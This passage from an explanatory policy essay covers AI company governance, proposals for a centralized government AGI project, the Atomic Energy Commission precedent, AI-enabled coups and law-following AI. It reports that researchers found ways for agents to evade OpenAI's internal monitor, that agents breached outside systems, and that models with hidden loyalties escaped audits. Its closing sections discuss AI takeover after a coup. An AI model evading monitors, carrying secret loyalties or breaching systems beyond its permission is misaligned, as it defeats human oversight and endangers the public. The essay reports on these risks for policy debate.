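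### Whether the companies are safer hands

Sanders and Ackerman are right that the public has little say over the people who now decide. According to Fortune's October 2026 description of Anthropic's filing to sell shares, ordinary shareholders get almost no say either. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders' joint company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can keep that vote even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

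This share gives the founders more power than the golden share gives Trump over US Steel. The founders could use it to resist investors who wanted to release a dangerous model, and the trustees have no shares of their own to protect. But nobody elects either group, and Anthropic can amend the trust's powers. Competition has also led Anthropic to loosen its core safety policy, which it did in February on the day Amodei met Hegseth, according to DW. The company blamed the lack of federal regulation and said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

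On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

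METR published reviews of both companies that month. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling the problem out. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. At OpenAI, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to evade it. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as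 GPT-6 Astra.

These weaknesses matter because agents from both companies have already got into outside computer systems. When TIME raised reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, Trump threatened penalties but added that he did not have to destroy the industry. The government would find it harder to impose penalties on a company it partly owned.

The companies are slightly more open to outside scrutiny than the administration. They gave METR access and let it publish criticism, while the White House is withholding all seven pages of its framework for reviewing models. The companies also cannot arrest anyone, and a customer who distrusts one developer can go to another. But outsiders have less power to reverse the companies' decisions. Courts have blocked several of the administration's orders and voters can replace a president, while no outsider can outvote Anthropic's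 founders. METR's access also depended on the companies' consent. A legal right to inspect them would make that consent unnecessary, and it would not require the government to own any shares.

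## Proposals for a single government AI project

Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public a half stake in each large AI developer, but the developers would keep competing. Other proposals would end that competition by moving the most advanced AI work into one project that the government runs or directs. Their supporters often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The AI project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far outdo people.

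### From a forecast to a design

The best-known version of this idea is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The essays are as much a forecast as a proposal. Aschenbrenner expected the government to start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could safely handle superintelligence. The laboratories might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, with a few hundred key researchers at a secure site, and the government would not necessarily buy them.

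That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation in its annual report, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data centre companies long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. The original Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, with DuPont and the University of California running large parts of it.

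In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues for this partly on grounds of cost. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, more than almost any company could raise.

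*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for how such a project would work internally, but takes no position on whether the government should build one. Staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block training of the next model. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work. Another unit would plan for theft of model weights, foreign military threats and an internal power grab. The project would also develop ways to verify an international agreement and limit how far AI systems could take over the research.

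The government might do all this without buying a company. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests officials could use the Defense Production Act to make developers accept government contracts and to direct most of the available computing power to the project. No one else could then train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without new legislation.

### What the administration has and hasn't adopted

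The current policy closest to these proposals is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. AI companies are to work with universities and national laboratories on scientific breakthroughs, as Beaumont reported in *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (2025). The Energy Department runs the mission and is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers and research data. The mission also pools public and private resources under federal direction, but its goal is scientific discovery. Developers continue to train their own models, and the officials running the mission cannot order them to stop.

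On 6 November 2026 Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He was probably endorsing AI in general rather than something more ambitious, because in September he had ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026).

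He has been less consistent about China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes Trump saying days later that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leader doesn't open up its technology. At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", a remark collected in jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

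Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the main guardrail was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither position is a plan for a state project, and Trump has said he would not nationalise the developers.

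### Why one project might be safer

One argument for merging the developers is that competition discourages caution, since a company that spends three months on extra tests may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Another is that more developers mean more chances of a disaster. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. A single project would remove the commercial rivalry and leave one developer that could lose control instead of five, but it might be larger and more reckless than any of the companies it replaced.

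Another argument for a single project is that it would be easier to secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to guard, and intelligence agencies could help protect them.

A single project could also pause development for longer than competing companies could. Suppose the leading American developer is a month ahead of the next one, and all of them are a year ahead of China. The leader can pause for only a month before a competitor overtakes it, whereas a merged project could spend most of the year on safety. Supporters think the extra time matters most once AI reaches roughly human level, because researchers could then study systems close to the dangerous ones before building anything stronger.

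*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts parts of this argument but doubts the conclusion. It points out that teams inside one project would still compete, and that regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competitors also examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies would have had. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Politicians who had created a project to beat China might also be the people least willing to use its lead to pause.

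### What outsiders would lose

The Fable 5 affair shows one benefit of having several developers. Anthropic could dispute the government's alarm by running the same test on other companies' models. If the government's own project had built the only frontier model, outsiders would have had no comparable model to test and few experts outside the project to consult.

A single government project would also leave customers without alternatives. A company that sells AI has a reason to offer its best model to as many people as it can, while a government project could keep its best model for itself. That exclusive access could help a small group seize power. Forethought argues that a president would find it easier to integrate one project with the government than several, and that the project's managers could more easily build hidden loyalties into a model without anyone noticing.

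Designers can try to restore some of the benefits of competition. In one version that Forethought considers, the project would only train and safety-test the basic models, and private companies would adapt them and sell versions almost as good as the best. But this arrangement would depend on government policy, and a state monopoly would lose very little if it stopped sharing its models, whereas a company loses money when it stops serving its customers. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board has a similar weakness, because Trump has already dismissed members of boards that Congress meant to be independent.

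Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance but calls the question very unclear. The answer depends heavily on one's estimate of the risk that people will lose control of AI. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a greater danger of tyranny in exchange for even a modest improvement in safety. They would still need to believe that the project would slow down when safety required it, which depends largely on what China does.

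### The race with China

Supporters of a state project often take the race as a given and consider only how to win it. They argue that if superintelligence would let its first owner defeat every other military, the United States cannot allow China to build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would confer this military advantage, and try to show that this makes racing irrational.

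Superintelligence would confer such an advantage only if it arrived suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. But then China would have reason to attack an American project that it saw nearing success, perhaps with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the premise that both states are well informed. It could also avoid the danger if nobody could detect the project, which is implausible for something that needs enormous data centres, or if China expected to win, which means that America might lose.

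Winning would also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower a superpower's army could also overpower the state that built it, and that the faster its abilities grew, the harder it would be to control. If the builders kept control, courts and legislatures could not easily check their power at home. A secret crash programme would make both problems worse.

They conclude from this that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a trust dilemma. Higher numbers are better for the United States.

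| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is much worse, say −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be above seven eighths. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more confidence each side needs in the other's promise, so an agreement depends heavily on inspections.

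Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the most capable models available are commercial products and the same kind of data centre can train a model or serve its customers. A country may also need less hardware to cheat as methods improve. A second objection is that leaders may rank the outcomes differently from their citizens. A president who expected to control a superintelligence might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and the payoffs would then form a prisoner's dilemma again.

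Some signs suggest that China's leadership sees the danger. jacquesthibs notes that four days before Trump's "guardrails" remark, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. If so, the United States would have room to be more careful without merging its developers, and announcing a Manhattan Project might reduce that lead by provoking China into a similar effort.

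### The Atomic Energy Commission

The wartime project lasted only a few years, but the agency that replaced it ran atomic energy for nearly three decades, so the agency is better evidence of how a permanent state project might behave. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

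The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of atomic energy to five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. Their Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army in January 1947. It owned the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that produced it. A military liaison committee could object to the commission's decisions, but the president settled any dispute.

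Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but the act made data on atomic weapons, fissionable material and atomic power secret from the moment they were created until the commission released them. The rule could apply even to private citizens who had never seen a government file. In 1979 the government used the act's successor to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Officials dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

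Congress gave itself an unusually strong check in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a body of nine senators and nine representatives. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and the committee handled all atomic energy bills in both chambers. No committee has comparable authority over AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) places accountability for military AI within the executive branch, describing a chain of command from the people through the president to the warfighter. However, the joint committee's members became enthusiasts for nuclear power and weapons, and few others in Congress knew enough to challenge them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

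### What secrecy protected

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. They told almost none of the patients what they were doing. In April 1947 a commission official ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The commission later helped fund research in which boys at a Massachusetts state school ate breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers.

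A congressional subcommittee described many such experiments in 1986 but attracted little attention. In November 1993, 46 years after the order to hide the documents, the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the plutonium patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began opening the files. An advisory committee appointed by President Bill Clinton reported in 1995 that federal agencies had sponsored about 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Civilian control had not prevented the concealment, and the order shows that officials used secrecy to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits as well as to protect weapons.

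The commission also used security rules against its most famous adviser. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, chaired a committee of scientists that in October 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to that bomb. At a four-week hearing the next spring, the commission's lawyers used secret documents that his lawyers could not see. The FBI had been tapping his telephone and passing on what he told his lawyers. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against him. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

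A single AI project would probably require clearances too. The researchers whom OpenAI fired in October can look for work at another developer, but someone who lost a clearance in a state monopoly would have nowhere else in the country to do frontier research. Since *Egan*, judges have been reluctant to review decisions to revoke clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent in which a surrogate speaks for the objector, who stays anonymous. That might have helped a junior engineer at the commission, but not Oppenheimer, whose job was to give advice under his own name.

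The commission's third problem was a conflict of interest that grew out of its success. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence and made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1965 staff updated an old study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could be far more serious than previously estimated. The commission chose not to publish the results, which came out only in 1973. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. A state AI project would have the same conflict from the start, because it would judge the safety of its own models. Hastings-Woodhouse's board and auditors would be part of the project, even though twenty years' experience with nuclear power led Congress to create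 a separate regulator.

### How well the precedent fits

The atomic record gives mixed support to the claim that one body could pause. Three of the five commissioners sided with Oppenheimer's committee against the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviets resumed testing. Central control made it simple for the United States to stop once the Soviet Union did too, as Katzke and Futerman's argument would predict.

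The precedent for preventing theft is discouraging. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first test device in 1949 was close to a copy. The 1946 act also cut Britain, an ally, off from work it had helped to start, and Britain built its own bomb by 1952. Belfield's partnership is meant to avoid that outcome, as are some of the models in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), including one based on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and other countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The precedent is more encouraging on monopoly, because the commission created a competitor for itself by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Scientists at the two laboratories have examined each other's designs ever since. A state AI project could set up rival teams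 in the same way, though both would answer to the same president.

AI, like atomic energy, depends on scarce equipment. Belfield finds the supply chain for advanced chips even more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology, with only one to three companies at many of its steps. But a thief can copy a model's weights in full and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. A rule making AI research secret from birth would also come very late, since companies and universities have published many of the basic methods and foreign developers already use them.

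Frontier AI differs from the atomic bomb most in who built it and who uses it. In 1946 Congress transferred laboratories, factories and secrets that the government already owned, and the government was the bomb's only customer. Private investors paid for frontier AI, so the government would have to compensate them or keep their companies as contractors, and hospitals, law firms and hundreds of millions of individuals already use the products. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, expects commercial AI and a classified military version to develop separately, with the government running open-weight models that no vendor can withdraw. This arrangement would spare civilian users, but it relies on the claim that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, and in the 2026 cyber tests they had not.

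Congress ended the government's full monopoly on atomic energy after eight years, when companies wanted to use it to generate electricity. The government kept control of the weapons and licensed companies to run reactors. That division would be harder to draw for AI, because the same model can repair a bank's software or attack it.

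## The danger of a power grab carried out with AI

A single government project would make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI, but the group might succeed without one. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, overthrow an established democracy. Much of their argument is a forecast, because it concerns systems that outdo the best human experts at strategy, administration, weapons design and hacking. Officials planning a coup would first need AI that obeyed them, and they could use federal leverage over the companies, through blacklists, export orders and delays, to get it.

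### Fewer people who can say no

A leader who wants to ignore an election result or shut down a legislature needs soldiers to hold buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007), while one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. These numbers are invented, and real people's choices aren't independent because they watch what their colleagues do, but a plot that uses AI in place of people gives fewer people the chance to object.

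Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a particular leader. This can happen without anyone tampering with the systems. If an agency replaces its analysts, lawyers and eventually its armed guards with AI that does whatever the agency's head wants, the head no longer has to persuade people to carry out orders.

Someone with access to a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly serves one person while behaving normally for everyone else. An army might test the model, approve it and install it widely without discovering that loyalty.

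The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A small group with such access could plan and hack better than its opponents, who might not know what they were facing.

Government officials and company leaders would have different advantages in a power grab. A president already commands the armed forces and can make an unlawful order look routine, but has to get the AI from someone else. Executives control how models are trained and see new ones first, but they have no army, so they would need to build hidden loyalties into systems the military buys or have exclusive access to new models for a long time. Stronger federal powers over developers would make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. The two groups might also cooperate, for example if a company gave a president obedient models in return for protection from its competitors.

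### What insiders have done in past coups

About half of coup attempts fail. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Some fail because insiders refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

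A more recent case comes from South Korea, an established democracy. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems that followed Yoon's orders efficiently might have emptied the chamber before the vote.

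But insiders don't always refuse. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghanaian coups, finds that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting one another. They may therefore go along with a plotter who looks certain to succeed. A leader who meets a refusal can also often find someone more willing. In October 1973 Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the third-ranking official dismissed him that evening. The refusals set off a public outcry, though, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

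Most democracies that have declined in recent decades did so without a coup. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes elected leaders who weaken courts, the press and the opposition step by step, often through laws that a friendly legislature passes. Civil servants usually carry out these steps because each one looks legal, so AI could speed up the process but would not remove much resistance.

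### How much of the scenario exists already

The claim that AI will replace the people a ruler needs is still a forecast. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and federal agencies employ roughly two million civilians. Maven helps military staff choose targets, but the Pentagon says people approve the strikes. Some drones in Ukraine can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators, but that is a narrow military task, and occupying a capital would require machines to do far more.

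Some officials want to automate the civil service. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official who told the Washington Post in February 2025 that the goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines". Federal agencies lost more than 200,000 employees that year, but mainly because people resigned, retired or were dismissed. The government did not have AI ready to do most of their jobs.

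*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers built test models with hidden loyalties. Outside auditors mostly missed these loyalties, even when told whom the model served, while checks of the training data found them reliably. The experiment shows that hidden loyalties are technically possible, but not that any developer has built them into a model for a power grab. An army that tests a finished model without seeing how it was trained could therefore be fooled.

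Exclusive access has partly happened. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model make the risk of a power grab more concrete. A group with a large enough lead in hacking might be able to disable an opponent's autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, though this would matter only once armies depended on such weapons. Anthropic also shared Mythos with other organisations, and rivals soon had strong hacking models of their own. A secret lead of a year would be far more dangerous than a publicly known lead of a few weeks.

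### Reasons to doubt it

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that powerful general-purpose technologies take decades to spread because organisations have to change how they work. AI has improved very quickly since then, but their point about organisations still applies. An army has to buy machines, maintain them and trust them in battle before it can do without soldiers. Congress would have years to notice the change in military budgets. The argument is weaker for office work, where an agency could replace an analyst with software it already has.

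The United States also has many centres of power. States run elections and usually command their own National Guard units, and police officers work for thousands of separate agencies. A president who controlled every federal computer would still face these states and agencies. Opponents would have AI too, unless the plotters had kept the best systems to themselves.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seized power with AI could not easily use people to keep that AI under control. If the AI's real goals differed from the plotter's, the coup would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This might deter a cautious leader. But ambitious people often overestimate their control, so the argument can also be a reason to worry about a human coup and an AI takeover together.

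Given these objections, a sudden coup in the next year or two is unlikely. The objections are less reassuring about a government that automates one office at a time, because nobody would need to intend a coup until AI had replaced most of the people who could have refused to take part.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents (systems that can carry out computer tasks on their own) should obey their users only within the law. An agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". It might still obey the law if its user was likely to be caught, but it would have no other reason to.

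Their example of a prison warden shows why suing afterwards may not be enough. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. An angry warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner is permanently harmed. He can sue a human warden under a civil rights statute, and the state will usually pay the damages. But the statute allows suits only against a "person". If an AI warden forged the note, the prisoner could not sue it, the staff it deceived would not have knowingly done anything wrong, and the state might be immune.

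The proposal for law-following AI has the same problem. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) concedes that telling an AI to follow the law is currently like telling a cow to, because the law puts duties on persons. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that legislators give AI agents duties but not rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this with Spanish law, which already recognises some entities that lack legal personality. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Lawfare, 2026), several critics at the workshop found the idea unworkable without some procedural rights, such as a right to appeal, and others feared that it would distract attention from the companies that build the agents.

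Congress could avoid much of this dispute by putting the duty on the government instead. It could forbid agencies to use an AI agent for sensitive work until the agent had passed a test of whether it obeys the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say the test should include cases in which someone tells the agent to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues add that courts could cancel official decisions made by agents that had not passed, and that the government could run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents.

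### How a machine would decide what is legal

An agent would first have to find the laws that apply to an order and compare them with the facts. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code. Lawfare reports that one model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and another earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam questions supply the facts, while an agent may have no way to check what it is told, such as a claim that a building is full of armed rebels.

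O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to reach a conclusion. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but then it might adopt an eccentric theory and act on it everywhere at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to judges whose authority people already accept. The prediction must leave out illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. A larger problem is that some rules that bind the president almost never reach a court, so the agent may have no decisions to learn from.

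Even when courts rule, they can disagree. In 2025 Trump took control of National Guard troops under a statute that applies when a president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". His lawyers read those words to mean civilian law enforcement. One appeals court allowed his deployment in California, and another blocked the one in Illinois. In December the Supreme Court said the words probably meant the regular military, and left the Illinois deployment blocked. An AI agent asked to plan the Illinois deployment before any court had ruled on it could have made a reasonable case that it was legal or that it was illegal.

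An agent therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. Refusing every order with at least a 10% chance of being illegal would stop much ordinary government work, while refusing only at 90% would mean obeying many orders that courts later struck down. The threshold could depend on the harm, because officials can call back a convoy but cannot undo shooting into a crowd. For intermediate cases, the agent could hand the decision to a named person who would be legally responsible for it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could stay out of constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. This would preserve the old check of soldiers refusing illegal orders, as long as enough soldiers remained.

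### When the president says it is legal

A leader planning a coup would probably claim to be acting lawfully. The president and the attorney general can issue legal interpretations that bind everyone else in the executive branch. Trump reinforced this with a February 2025 executive order that forbids employees to present a conflicting interpretation as the government's position. If AI agents had to accept every such interpretation, a single memorandum could make them all obey, much as secret legal opinions once authorised warrantless wiretapping. But allowing the agents to reject an interpretation would mean letting AI overrule the president on a question of law.

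O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require this. Under *Youngstown*, a president's power would be at its weakest if he ignored such a statute, but government lawyers would argue that Congress cannot take away the commander-in-chief's authority over the armed forces. Congress would have a stronger case for requiring agents to refuse a short list of acts whatever the executive's lawyers say, such as defying a final court order or using force to stop Congress from meeting. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether a particular order called for one of those acts.

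Law-following AI would not stop a leader who changed the law first. An agent that obeys statutes will carry out a statute that packs a court or shuts a newspaper, unless it judges the statute unconstitutional. Emergency laws already give presidents broad powers. Law-following AI would be most useful against an open seizure of power like the one Yoon attempted, and much less useful against the slow decline of democracy that Bermeo describes.

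### The military's objection

The Pentagon could object that a vendor would be placing its own judgment between elected leaders and their weapons, as it said of Anthropic's contract limits. Because the company would train the model to refuse, its reading of the law would apply in every unit that used the model. A commander can question a reluctant officer, explain the intelligence or replace the officer, but a model may refuse without warning in the middle of an attack. Lawfare describes the case of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and leaves allied troops exposed. The law of war is hard to apply mechanically because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no formula for doing so. Long tests before each deployment could also leave the United States behind an enemy that skipped them.

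Supporters reply that American soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is obviously illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. In 1973 a military appeals court upheld the murder conviction of Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had been following orders when he killed civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Holding a model to the same standard would not add a vendor's policy to the law, and it would be consistent with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", which does not cover unlawful ones.

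Officials do not always welcome human soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they could refuse such orders, and Trump called the video "seditious behavior". Hegseth then tried to reduce the retired rank of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a former navy captain, but a federal judge blocked him in February 2026.

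The comparison with soldiers has limits. When one soldier wrongly refuses an order, others can usually take over, and a court-martial can examine the decision later. If thousands of weapons run the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. This is a good reason to limit refusals to clear cases and give commanders a fast way to refer doubtful ones to a person. The military should also worry about a model that wrongly obeys, because none of the other machines running it would refuse.

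### Who checks the check

Whoever sets the test for law-following AI could weaken the test. A president who wanted compliant agents could lower the passing score or grant an exemption for national security. If the vendor ran the test, its executives could pass off their own preferences as law, or hide that the model was loyal to them. An outside tester that answered to Congress or the courts would be safer. It would need to see the training data as well as the finished model, and to check every update, because any one of them could stop the model from refusing illegal orders.

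The tester would also have to vary who gives the order. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's nationality, the language, the people affected, or whether the user is a person or another AI. Developers' policies already ban some of this help. *PowerBench* cites Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who found that eight models generally preferred democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. A model might also refuse a stranger's unlawful request but accept it from someone who claimed to be a general.

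Judges would also gain power if agents followed court rulings automatically. One district judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the government overnight, which would give people a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to three district judges chosen at random from around the country. This would limit the effect of one judge's unusual views, but it would be slow in an emergency unless a panel was always on call.

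Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them with discretion, so an AI agent that enforced every rule to the letter could make life miserable without breaking any law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should not follow every law with equal strictness, and would start with the most important ones, such as the Constitution and the ban on murder.

### Spreading out access and control

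The government could instead keep AI agents out of sensitive jobs entirely. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical, because agents could improve public services, officials may need them to supervise private AI, and foreign rivals would use them anyway. Congress could still keep humans in a few roles where being able to refuse an order matters most, such as commanding troops inside the country, and accept some loss of speed.

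Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the strongest AI systems among several institutions. If Congress, the courts and inspectors general had models as capable as the president's, they could search large sets of records for signs of abuse and would know what the executive's systems could do. Sharing the models more widely would also create more chances for theft, and the other branches would need their own computers, since an agency that hosted their models could cut them off. The current rules for early access to new models do not guarantee access for Congress.

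Agencies could also log the instructions they give to AI and store the logs where the people giving the instructions cannot delete them. Auditors with security clearances could then find a suspicious instruction without waiting for a leak. To prevent a coup, the auditors would have to read the logs promptly and be able to report to someone outside the executive branch.

Buying AI from more than one supplier would limit the damage from a hidden loyalty, because a company that had corrupted its own model would not control the others, and one company's model could check another's work. It would do less to restrain a president, who could demand obedient AI from every supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors accepted them.

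## Bills and safeguards that would bind the government

If a supplier refuses a president's terms, the government can buy from a rival, but a statute binds every president until Congress repeals it. In 2026 members of Congress drafted several bills on when officials may stop an AI model and how its developer could contest the decision. The leading bill would limit the government but also give it a clear legal power to shut models down, which it may not have now. Trump opposes new restrictions, and on 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

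### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

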